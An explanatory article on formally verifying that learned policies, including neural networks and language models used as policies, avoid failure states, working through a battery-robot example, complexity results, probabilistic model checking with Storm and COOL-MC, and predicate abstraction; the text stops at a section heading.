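# Verifying the safety of learned policies over large discrete state spaces, and choosing which states a guarantee should cover

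## What does it mean to verify that a learned policy is safe?

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation an agent can meet. Engineers once wrote such rules by hand or computed them as large tables, but many policies are now learned through training. An algorithm runs a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers) on a task and adjusts the numbers after each attempt. No person writes the resulting rule, and people can't understand it just by reading the numbers. Learned policies steer robots, drive cars and, in the case of language models, operate software. Testing a policy shows only how it behaves in the situations somebody thought to try. Verifying it means proving that it never causes a specified failure from any situation in a stated set, or else producing a run in which it does.

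Verification comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems and programs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes it as modeling the system and the requirement mathematically, then having an algorithm decide whether the system meets the requirement. For many neural networks, the requirement can't be written mathematically. For example, nobody can specify exactly which pictures show a dog. The requirement is easier to write for policies that have to avoid some event. A formula can define a collision as a condition on positions, even though good driving may be impossible to define.

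### States, runs and failures

A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, meaning that the state and the chosen action together determine what can happen next, regardless of what happened before. In a discrete system, a state is a list of values, one for each of a fixed set of variables, and each variable has finitely many possible values. A run starts in some state and moves from each state to the next by applying the policy's action, possibly forever.

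An action can have several possible outcomes. For example, a wheel may slip, or another vehicle may pull out. A model that lists the possible outcomes without their probabilities is non-deterministic, and a safety proof for it has to hold for every outcome at each step. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) compare this to a two-player game in which one player picks the actions and an opponent who wants a failure picks the outcomes.

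A safety claim also needs a start condition, which describes the states where the policy may begin, and a description of the fail states, in which the bad event has happened. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, write both as constraints on the variables, such as x ≤ y, so a short formula can describe an enormous number of states. The reachable states are those the policy can get to from the start condition through any possible outcomes of its actions. The policy is safe for that start condition if none of them is a fail state, even if another policy could reach one.

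### A robot with a battery

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor with ten positions, p = 0 to 9, and has a battery with charge b = 0 to 9. A state is a pair (p, b), so there are 100 states. Each move, left or right, uses one unit of charge, even when the robot pushes against an end wall and stays where it is. A charger at position 0 refills the battery to 9 before the robot moves. The robot fails if its charge is 0 at any other position, which makes nine fail states.

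Suppose training has produced the following policy. At position 0, move right. Elsewhere, move right if b is at least 6, and left otherwise.

From (0,9), the robot goes out through (1,8), (2,7) and (3,6) to (4,5), turns around, and comes back through (3,4), (2,3) and (1,2) to (0,1). There it recharges, and its next state is (1,8) again. Nine states are reachable and none of them is a fail state, so the policy is safe from (0,9). Here we verified safety by listing the reachable states, but a short proof can also verify it without the list.

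At (6,9) the robot has plenty of charge, so it moves right, through (7,8) and (8,7) to (9,6). With 6 units left, it still moves right, hits the wall and wastes a unit. It turns back only at (9,5) and runs out of charge at (4,0), four positions short of the charger. If it had gone left from the start, it would have reached the charger with 3 units left.

### Safe policies and safe states

Verifying a learned policy means checking whether that policy avoids failure from a given state. Whether any policy could do so is a separate question. A state is safe if some policy avoids all fail states from it, and unsafe otherwise.

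Schmalz and Jain put both questions in one notation. Let V^π(s) be 1 if s is a fail state, and otherwise the largest value of V^π among the states that can follow s when policy π acts. V^π(s) is therefore 1 if even one possible sequence of outcomes leads to a fail state, and π is safe from s exactly when V^π(s) = 0. The state itself is safe when V*(s), the smallest value of V^π(s) over all policies, is 0. This requires a single policy that avoids failure under every outcome, not just a policy for each outcome that would have avoided failure in that case.

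The robot can go straight back to the charger in p moves, using p units, and no other plan uses fewer, so a state is safe exactly when p is at most b. That holds in 55 of the 100 states, but the policy is safe from only 35 of those 55.

| State | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is safe from it | 35 | (0,9) |
| Safe, but the policy fails from it | 20 | (6,9) |
| Unsafe, though nothing has failed yet | 36 | (8,7) |
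| Fail state | 9 | (4,0) |

In the two middle rows, a better policy would make the 20 states safe, but the only remedy for the 36 is to avoid reaching them or to change the robot. Schmalz and Jain define a fault as a safe state together with a chosen action that can lead to an unsafe one. On the run from (6,9), the fault is the second move, from (7,8) to (8,7), since (7,8) is still safe. A repair of the policy would have to begin with that move.

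Vinzent and colleagues use "unsafe" for what we call fail states. We keep the two terms separate because a state like (8,7) looks ordinary, with most of the battery left, but the robot can no longer avoid reaching a fail state from there.

Non-determinism can greatly reduce the number of safe states. If any move might slip, leaving the robot in place but still using a unit of charge, a worst-case proof must allow for a slip at every step. No state away from the charger is then safe, however unlikely a long streak of slips might be.

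The start condition matters just as much. The policy is safe if the robot always starts at (0,9), but unsafe if it may start anywhere with a full battery. All ten full-battery states are safe states, but the policy fails from eight of them. If the start condition includes any of the 45 unsafe states, no policy is safe. Safety in this sense only requires avoiding failure, so a robot that pushed against the wall beside its charger forever would satisfy it. Some definitions add a goal. For example, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) requires every run to reach a goal set as well as stay out of the forbidden set.

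### Sound, complete and incomplete methods

A verification method is sound if whatever it declares safe really is safe. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always returns either "safe" or "unsafe". An incomplete method may return "unknown".

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A program that returned "unknown" for every policy would be sound but useless. Checking every state the robot can reach, as above, is both sound and complete, because there are finitely many states and so the search must end.

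It is unsound to treat the absence of failures in testing as proof of safety. Suppose the start condition consists of the 35 states from which the robot's policy is safe, plus (2,9), from which it fails. A tester who draws 20 starting states at random, with replacement, will miss (2,9) about 57% of the time. A single failing run, however, refutes the safety claim, provided it is a run of the real system and not just of a simplified model.

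### One decision or a whole run

Much of neural network verification concerns a single decision. The analyst specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, then checks whether the network maps any of those inputs to a forbidden output. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead, which must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within some noise range. They call this step-wise verification and contrast it with multi-step verification, which covers whole runs. Control engineers make the same distinction between open-loop and closed-loop verification. Step-wise verification is attractive because it requires no model of the environment.

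But a policy can meet a sensible requirement at every step and still fail later in the run. Suppose the battery robot must head back whenever it is away from the charger with 5 units or fewer. A second requirement, which seems closer to safety, is that it must never step into a fail state if another move would avoid it. The policy meets both requirements in every state. It meets the second because no single move can empty the battery with 2 or more units, and with exactly 1 unit the choice matters only at p = 1, where the policy correctly goes left. The policy would therefore pass a step-wise check of both requirements, even though it fails from 20 states where failure was avoidable.

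The problem is the combined effect of the decisions. The robot's survival depends on its margin b − p, the charge that would be left after a direct return. Each step to the right uses one unit of charge and lengthens the way home by one, so it reduces the margin by two. Starting from (6,9), two such steps take the margin from 3 to 1 to −1. Neither requirement includes the margin, so checking them can't detect this loss. One could write a requirement that did include it, but choosing that requirement would take an understanding of the whole run beforehand.

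ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories when another aircraft comes near. Its original design used a very large table, which an early prototype replaced with a set of neural networks about a thousand times smaller. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of single decisions made by 45 of these networks. For instance, the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never do so when it is close and on a collision course.

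Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether aircraft following the networks' advisories avoid each other. They modelled both aircraft and rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. They then worked backwards from near-collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) to see whether any chain of advisories led there from an initial state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. Where the rounded system failed, they refined the grid until they found near-collisions that also occur without rounding.

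Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, advisories followed instantly and exactly, and an intruder that only flies straight. These assumptions all favoured the system, which makes the result more damaging, since a collision-avoidance system ought at least to work under ideal conditions. The result does not contradict the earlier proofs, which were about individual advisories. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe, but this proof again applies to a particular start condition and, strictly, only to the rounded system.

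Research has been slow to shift toward verifying sequences of decisions. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues observed that most work on verifying networks looked only at single calls to the network. Three years later, Marzari and colleagues still describe step-wise tools as the most mature class and note that multi-step verification lacks standard benchmarks.

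### Why one query about a network is hard

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the result. The most common function in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. A policy network typically has one input per state variable and one output per action, and the policy chooses the action with the highest output.

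A very small network of this kind can represent the robot's policy. It always scores "left" at 5.5 and scores "right" at b + 6·ReLU(1 − p). Away from the charger, the second term is zero, so "right" scores higher exactly when b is at least 6. At the charger, where p = 0, the term adds 6, so "right" always scores higher.

To check a whole set of inputs at once, a verifier can push ranges of values through the network in place of single values. This gives bounds on the outputs, and the bounds are sound if every output the network can really produce lies inside them. How to read them is a point where mistakes are easy:

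- If the bounds miss every forbidden output, no input in the region can produce one, and the region is safe with respect to that property.
- If the bounds overlap a forbidden output, nothing is settled. The overlap may come from a real violation or only from slack in the bounds.

A network from Bollig's notes shows why bounds can be loose. It computes the larger of two numbers as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂). Both inputs range from 0 to 1, and the property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1.5. The true output never exceeds 1. But when each term is bounded separately, the first two can each be as large as 1 and the third is 0, so the upper bound is 2 and the check is inconclusive. This bound ignores the fact that the first term is large only when x₂ is small. Splitting the region at x₂ = 0.5 tightens it. The first two terms are at most 1 and 0.5 in the lower half, and at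 most 0.5 and 1 in the upper half, so the upper bound is 1.5 in both halves and the property holds.

Cutting and bounding again in this way is called branch and bound. Akinwande and colleagues explain that the bounds alone are sound but may be too loose to certify anything, and that branching restores completeness.

In a third case, the bounds lie entirely inside the forbidden set, so every input in the region is a violation. Marzari and colleagues use this as their definition of a violation in bound-based verification. A region that meets this definition does contain a violation, but failing to meet it doesn't show that the region is safe, since a region with a single bad input would also fail.

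Branching can take a very long time. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs 0), and once every ReLU's status is fixed, the network is linear and the query is easy to answer. But n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of statuses, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in each ACAS Xu network. The method of Katz and colleagues splits on a ReLU only when necessary, and in their experiments it never had to split on many of them. They also argued that no method can avoid long running times in the worst case, because the query is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in NP, and no known algorithm solves them all in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

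Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) closed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The original proof used the offending input as the certificate, but an input is a list of real numbers, and the proof did not show that those numbers could be kept short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive ReLUs. Given that list, a standard linear program finds an offending input that matches it or shows that none exists. It follows that the query takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

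The hardness half of the proof encodes 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". With inputs of 0 and 1, the expression 1 − x negates x, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z) equals 1 if at least one of x, y and z is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the values of all the clauses, so its output equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies every one. A fast way to decide whether that output is possible would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. When inputs are real numbers, the proof needs an extra component to force them to 0 or 1, and the original version of that component did not work. Policies over discrete variables don't need the extra component, because a variable with two values is already 0 or 1.

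Most attempts to make the problem easy by restricting it have failed. Sälzer and Lange showed that it stays hard for networks with one layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to any input region that contains an open set, however simple its shape. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), small and sparse weights do not help either. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) that the query is NP-complete even for deep networks only four neurons wide with a single number as input. Asking whether *every* input is acceptable is coNP-complete, so "no" answers to that question have short certificates. At width one the problem is easy, and widths two and three remain open.

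These are all worst-case results. They show that every known fast method fails on some networks of each kind, but not that it will fail on a given trained policy. As far as anyone knows, then, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the practical choice between branch and bound, which takes exponential time in the worst case, and a polynomial-time approximation, which gives up completeness.

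### Why there are so many states

The other source of difficulty is the size of the state space, which is a problem whether or not the policy is a neural network. A system with k variables of d values each has dᵏ states, so every added variable multiplies the total. The robot has 10² states, and a second battery with ten levels would bring that to 1,000. Schmalz and Jain work with problems of up to 80 integer variables bounded by 70, and 70⁸⁰ is roughly 10¹⁴⁸. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 10¹³⁹ seconds, while the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A verifier does not always have to check every state, since a policy may reach only a small part of the space, and algorithms that decide whether a single state is safe often explore very little of it, but neither is guaranteed in advance.

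Vinzent and colleagues point out that the two difficulties compound, because avoiding one tends to lead to the other. A method that checks states one at a time avoids NP-hard queries, since running the network on a single state is trivial, but the number of states can make it infeasible. A method that groups states has fewer cases to check, but at every step it must determine what the network does on a whole set of states.

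## When can every reachable state be checked one by one?

If a policy can reach few enough states, a computer can generate all of them and look for failures. Researchers call this explicit-state verification, because the computer stores every state individually. It works as follows:

1. Put the start state on a to-do list.
2. Take a state off the list and run the policy on it to get an action.
3. Use the model of the environment to find every state that can follow that action, and add any new ones to the list.
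4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

For the battery robot starting at (0,9), the loop runs nine times. The ninth state, (0,1), leads to (1,8), which the computer has already stored, so the list is empty and the search ends. The search never visits the other 91 states, which include all nine fail states. It checks so few states because step 3 ignores the actions that the policy didn't choose.

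The policy has to be memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current state. It can be a network with any number of layers, or something other than a network, because the computer simply runs it on one state at a time, as in normal use. Checking takes roughly the time to run the policy once multiplied by the number of reachable states, plus the time and memory needed for the transitions (the possible steps from one state to another).

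### From a list of states to a probability

If the model attaches no probabilities to outcomes, the policy is safe when no state on the list is a fail state. Many models do attach probabilities, which makes them Markov decision processes. Once the policy fixes the action in every state, only chance determines what happens next. The result is the induced Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step between them. A typical safety property is then "the probability of ever running out of fuel is below 0.1".

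Programs that decide such properties are probabilistic model checkers. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe a widely used one, Storm, which turns the question into a system of equations. Let x(s) be the probability of ever reaching a fail state from s. Then x(s) is 1 if s is a fail state and 0 if no fail state is reachable from s. Otherwise

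x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of stepping from s to s′ and the sum runs over all successors s′. Solving these equations gives the probability itself, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation would only estimate it from a sample of runs.

Suppose each of the robot's moves has a 0.1 probability of slipping and wasting a unit of charge. At (1,1) the robot needs one successful move, so it runs out with probability 0.1. At (2,2) it needs two successes in a row, and the equation gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Repeating the calculation back through the chain gives a probability of about 0.06 that the robot runs out on one round trip from the charger.

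Whether the robot meets a risk limit of 0.1 therefore depends on how many trips it has to make. It meets the limit for one trip but not for two, where the risk is about 0.12. The probability of *ever* running out is 1, because the robot keeps making trips and each carries the same risk. Analysts often cap the number of steps for this reason.

A property can also restrict what happens before the goal is reached. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the example of a robot that must have at least a 0.99 probability of reaching its goal without colliding first. Training rewards can penalise collisions, but they only trade them off against progress and can't enforce such a bound.

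### How far the method scales

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects Storm to standard software for training policies. The user describes the environment with short rules, each giving a condition, an action and the probabilities of its outcomes. The tool can then compute successor states on demand without building the full model.

In a taxi environment, where a car carries passengers and must not run out of fuel, the trained policy reached only 252 of 8,576 states, and COOL-MC built the chain in under five seconds. The reduction was much smaller in a collision-avoidance task, where an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. The policy reached 1,000,000 of 1,077,628 states, presumably because it has no control over where the obstacles go. Restricting the model to the policy's actions still cut the transitions from 119 million to 29 million,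 enough to fit the problem into a laptop's memory, which the full model had exceeded. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took under four. On a twelve-by-twelve grid, COOL-MC built a chain of almost 3 million states but failed to check it.

At the opposite extreme, a policy for ordering blood platelets, which expire within days, reached only 5,209 of 1,684,220 states, according to *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a later paper named after the same tool. The policy had a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps. In about half of those cases, stock had never fallen below five units beforehand, so staff would have had no warning. The full model was just small enough for Storm to analyse, and the best possible policy had a stockout probability of about 3 in 10 billion. Checking the trained policy alone would not have shown how much it could be improved.

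### A policy for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with repeated doses of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) studied a learned policy for choosing these doses. The model comes from about 17,000 intensive-care patient records and has 716 clinical states, most of which are clusters of similar patients. For each cluster, the policy takes 47 measurements as input, such as age and blood pressure. At each step, the policy picks one of 25 dose combinations. An extra start state leads to each clinical state with a probability equal to that state's frequency among admitted patients.

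The policy is a neural network that learned to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm. It then trained by trial and error, while a filter replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one.

The induced chain still had all 717 states because patients arrive in so many different conditions, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. Under the learned policy, the probability of survival was 0.8751. Storm's analysis of the full model showed that no policy can do better and that the worst would achieve 0.633. A purely worst-case analysis could not have distinguished these two policies, because some patients die under either.

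The figure of 0.8751 is an average over arriving patients, so it is not a guarantee for a patient in any particular condition. The equations also give a probability for each state, and a guarantee for every kind of patient would have to use the lowest of these.

Gross also tested which inputs the policy relies on by disconnecting them one at a time and rebuilding the chain. Survival fell most without the input for the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. A second method ranked the same input as the most important in 93.4% of states. The policy may therefore have learned to continue from the last dose without responding much to the patient's condition. This does no harm within the model, where past doses and present condition are correlated, but it could do harm where they aren't.

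The verified probability has the same limitation. It is correct for a model whose transitions reflect hospital practice between 2001 and 2012, and Gross warns against drawing medical conclusions from it.

### Policies that choose at random

Some policies choose their actions at random, for example "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. The 2022 version of COOL-MC handled them by following only the likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead follow every action that has a positive probability and weight its outcomes accordingly:

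P(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions. If the policy picks "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a given state with probability 0.2, it adds 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state.

The shortcut of following only the policy's most likely action can give badly wrong results. In a simplified version of the game Crazy Climber, where a climber must dodge falling objects, it gave 8,192 states and a collision probability of 0. The full policy could reach 40,960 states, and its collision probability was 1. As with the robot's slips, a small risk at each step can become a certainty over an unlimited run. In two other games, the shortcut happened to give the right probability of reaching the goal or colliding.

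A policy that samples its actions from probabilities also leaves more states to check. In all of these experiments, the policy could reach as many states as the full model contained, so checking only the reachable states ruled none out. This is expected because networks usually turn their scores into probabilities with a formula that gives every action some chance.

### Language models as policies

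Since the method only needs an action for each state, the policy can also be a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC in this way. An encoder I turns the state s into a text prompt, the language model f answers it, and a parser O extracts an action from the answer, so the policy is

π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

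Each prompt describes the task, gives the current values of some or all of the variables, and asks for only the name of an action. If the parser finds no valid action, it can use a default action. The researchers fixed the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so that the same prompt would always get the same answer.

The experiments tested five small models, run on the researchers' own computer, in three environments. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with four holes and moves as intended only a third of the time. The Taxi prompt included an instruction to avoid running out of fuel and the location of the gas station. In Stock Market, a trader tries to increase a sum of money without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, the number of reachable states, and the total time in seconds. The last row shows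 policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the environment).

| Policy | Frozen Lake: falls into water | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 (17 states, 15,276 s) | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
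| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0 (94 states, 133 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.18 (14 states, under 1 s) | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0 (130 states, under 1 s) |

Mistral's score of 0 on Frozen Lake is correct, because it never fell into the water, but its policy is useless for crossing the lake. It reached only four states, and none of them is the goal. A policy that answers "up" everywhere would produce the same four states and ten transitions, with the agent sliding back and forth along the top edge of the grid forever. The reinforcement-learning policy's score of 0.18 is a much better result, since the best possible chance of reaching the goal is 0.822.

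The comparison with reinforcement learning is also uneven, because the reinforcement learning policies had trained in the environments, while the language models had only the prompt. In Taxi, the trained policy had also learned to carry passengers, a task that was not in the prompt. The five language models are far weaker than current ones, so their scores are little evidence of what language models can do now.

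DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took about 15 minutes per state on Frozen Lake, although it is the smallest of the five models. Llama took roughly one second per state in Stock Market, but even at that rate, building the million-state collision-avoidance chain would take more than eleven days. COOL-MC built that chain in under an hour with a small network as the policy.

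### What a result about a language model covers

Such a result applies only to the combination of language model, prompt, parser and seed that was checked. Rewording the prompt creates a different policy, which could choose differently in any state and would need a new check. An agent that remembers its earlier steps would also need a new check. One could add the memory to the state, but then every possible history would count as a separate state. The result also does not cover answers sampled at random. Gross and Spieker's method would apply if the tool had the probability of each action, but Ollama, which ran the models, did not give access to the probabilities behind the answers.

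Fixing the seed doesn't always make a language model's answers repeatable either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that outputs can vary between runs even when the model always takes the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), because of rounding in the calculation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports the same problem for models accessed over the internet. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on the Lab's work, servers often process several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the server adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. A model might answer differently in deployment than it did during verification, even with the same prompt and seed.

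Running the model locally, as Gross and colleagues did, avoids interference from other users' requests. For small problems, storing the model's answers from verification and using them in deployment is more secure. The guarantee then applies to a fixed table of actions, and the language model is no longer needed.

A related option is to have the language model write a small network and then verify that network. Gross tested this in November 2026 with two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on Frozen Lake, Stock Market and a version of Taxi. The models received the environment's rules and wrote every weight of the network as a number. In all 18 runs, the first network they wrote achieved the best possible probability of success. The language model answered between one and eight times per run on average, rather than once per state, and the finished network always gives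 the same answer for a given state. But these environments are public, so the models may have seen them in training.

The experiments also show that the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of safety. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both passenger trips with certainty, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the result. In another run, the taxi also had to keep at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carried a passenger. The language model's corrections raised the share of optimal decisions from 37.9% to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement from 1 to 0. Only the model checker detected this, and one more round of corrections fixed it.

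A guarantee also covers only the states in the verified model. All six taxi networks completed two trips with certainty, but when Gross extended the task to three trips, two of the six never completed the third. The first check had not included the states after the second trip.

### When the reachable set becomes too large

The robot example shows two ways the reachable set can grow. If the robot starts from (0,9) and never slips, the set has 9 states. If its moves can slip, the set has 37, because the robot can now be at several positions with the same charge. If the robot never slips but may start anywhere with a full battery, the set has 69. The policy and the environment's 100 states are the same in all three cases.

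With only 100 states this hardly matters, but in larger systems either change can make the method infeasible. A broad start condition can include more states than any computer could list, even if the policy visits only a few from each starting point. Branching can also create too many states to list when several things vary independently, as the moving obstacles do, because each combination of their positions is a separate state.

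When the reachable set is too large to list, a verifier has to handle many states at once. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) does this by replacing the exact reachable set with a simpler model that includes every reachable state and possibly others. This requires the NP-hard queries about sets of inputs that checking states one by one avoids.

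## How can one proof cover many states at once?

A proof can also argue about a whole set of states without listing its members. For the battery robot, take the set of all states that meet at least one of these conditions:

- p = 0
- b is at least 6 and p + b is at most 10
- b is at most 5 and p is at most b

The set contains no fail state, because a fail state has b = 0 and p of at least 1, which breaks all three conditions. The policy also never leads out of the set:

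- At the charger, the robot refills and moves to (1,8), where b is at least 6 and p + b is 9.
- Away from the charger, if b is at least 6 and p + b is at most 10, the robot moves right. This adds one to p and takes one from b, so p + b stays the same. If b is now 5, then p is at most 5, so p is at most b.
- Away from the charger, if b is at most 5 and p is at most b, the robot moves left. Both numbers fall by one, so p is still at most b.

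A run that starts in the set therefore stays in it forever and never fails. The set contains exactly the 35 states from which the policy is safe, so three short checks cover all of them.

The same argument works for a system of any size. Suppose the corridor has 1,000 positions and the battery has 1,000 levels, which makes a million states, and the robot turns back once its charge drops to 500. Replacing 6, 10 and 5 in the conditions with 501, 1,000 and 500 gives a set of 251,000 states, and the same three checks prove that the policy is safe when it starts from any of them.

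A set like this is an inductive invariant. It contains every start state and no fail states, and when the policy acts from any state in the set, every possible next state is also in the set. Control engineers use the term "forward-invariant" for a set that a system never leaves. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) defines proven safety for AI-controlled systems as finding a forward-invariant set that contains no fail states. A discrete system needs no error margin, but when the analysis uses a grid to approximate a continuous system, the set must still contain no fail states after the analyst enlarges it by such a margin.

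Finding the set is the hard part, because the obvious candidates tend not to work. The 91 non-fail states don't form an invariant, because the policy leaves them when it goes from (2,1) to (1,0). The 55 safe states, where p is at most b, don't either, because it leaves them when it goes from (7,8) to (8,7). A working invariant has to include some fact about when this policy turns back. We know that fact for the robot, but nobody knows it in advance for a trained network.

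One approach is to verify a simpler policy in place of the network. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the network verifiers of the time were ineffective for controllers that run indefinitely in systems with complex dynamics. Its method learns a simple program that imitates the network, proves an invariant for the program, and lets the program take over whenever the network is about to leave that invariant. The guarantee covers the network and program together, so the network alone may still be unsafe.

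### Grouping states with predicates

Policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the network and builds the invariant automatically. It needs a list of predicates, which are linear constraints on the variables, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. An abstract state assigns true or false to every predicate and represents all the real states in which the predicates have those values.

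For the robot, take the predicates p = 0, b ≥ 6, p + b ≤ 10 and p ≤ b. They have 16 combinations of true and false, but only eight of these match any state. Starting from (0,9), the policy can reach four of the eight:

| Abstract state | Real states | Where the policy can lead |
|---|---|---|
| At the charger, b ≥ 6 | 4 | Away from the charger, b ≥ 6, p + b ≤ 10 |
| Away from the charger, b ≥ 6, p + b ≤ 10 | 10 | The same abstract state, or away from the charger with b ≤ 5 and p ≤ b |
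| Away from the charger, b ≤ 5, p ≤ b | 15 | The same abstract state, or at the charger with b ≤ 5 |
| At the charger, b ≤ 5 | 6 | Away from the charger, b ≥ 6, p + b ≤ 10 |

These four contain the same 35 states as before, and none is a fail state.

The abstraction has a transition from abstract state A to abstract state A′ if the policy's action can lead from at least one real state in A to a real state in A′. Replacing each state on a real run with its abstract state therefore gives a path in the abstraction. If a real run led from a start state to a fail state, its abstract path would lead from an abstract state containing a start state to one containing a fail state. If the abstraction has no such path, no such run exists, and the policy is safe.

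An abstract path to failure may be spurious, meaning that no real run follows it. The path can enter an abstract state A′ at one real state and leave it from another, even if no run connects the two.

The computer builds only the part of the abstraction that the policy can reach from the start condition. It must repeat the search for each new start condition, but Vinzent and colleagues found the method practical only with the abstraction restricted in this way.

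### What the solver has to decide

For each possible abstract transition, the tool sends a query to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints or shows that there are none. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories.) Suppose the question is whether the robot can go directly from "away from the charger, b ≥ 6, p + b ≤ 10" to a state where b′ ≤ 5 and p′ > b′. The solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy all of these:

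1. The old state is in the first group: p ≥ 1, b ≥ 6, p + b ≤ 10.
2. The network chooses "right": h = max(0, 1 − p) and b + 6h > 5.5.
3. The robot moves right: p ≤ 8, p′ = p + 1, b′ = b − 1.
4. The new state is in the second group: b′ ≤ 5, p′ > b′.

The query has no solution. The charge b can drop to 5 or less only from b = 6, where p is at most 4, so p′ is at most 5 and b′ is exactly 5. The abstraction therefore has no transition between these groups. If an action has several possible outcomes, the tool sends a query for each one.

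Predicate abstraction for systems without a policy dates from 1997 and uses the same query without item 2. For a real network, item 2 takes the most computation because each ReLU adds a choice between two cases. Still, each query contains only one copy of the network, however long the runs are. Bounded model checking looks for a failing run of a given length, and its query contains a copy of the network for every step.

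The method works for any kind of policy if some solver can handle item 2. For example, *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* applies it to collections of decision trees.

### Cheaper checks before the exact one

Exact queries over whole numbers are so slow that a version of the tool using only these rarely finished. Vinzent and colleagues therefore start with easier queries, which have fewer or looser constraints. If an easier query has no solution, the exact query has none either.

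One way is to leave constraints out of the query. Without item 2, the query tests whether any policy could make the transition, which is quick because it doesn't involve the network. Without items 3 and 4, it tests whether the network chooses the action anywhere in the group. If the network never does, the tool can skip every transition from that group that uses the action.

Another way is to let the variables take fractional values. Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks, can then answer the query. If it finds no solution, the transition doesn't exist. If it finds one, the solution may depend on a fraction. For example, the robot's network would choose "right" at a charge of b = 5.7, which the battery can never have. The tool then splits the query into b ≤ 5 and b ≥ 6 and tries each part, repeating this until it finds a solution in whole numbers or rules out every part.

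The tool can also skip the splitting and accept every solution with fractions. This is sound because it can only add transitions, but an added transition may create a spurious path to failure and prevent a proof. In the experiments, splitting to get exact answers took only slightly longer.

### Finding the predicates automatically

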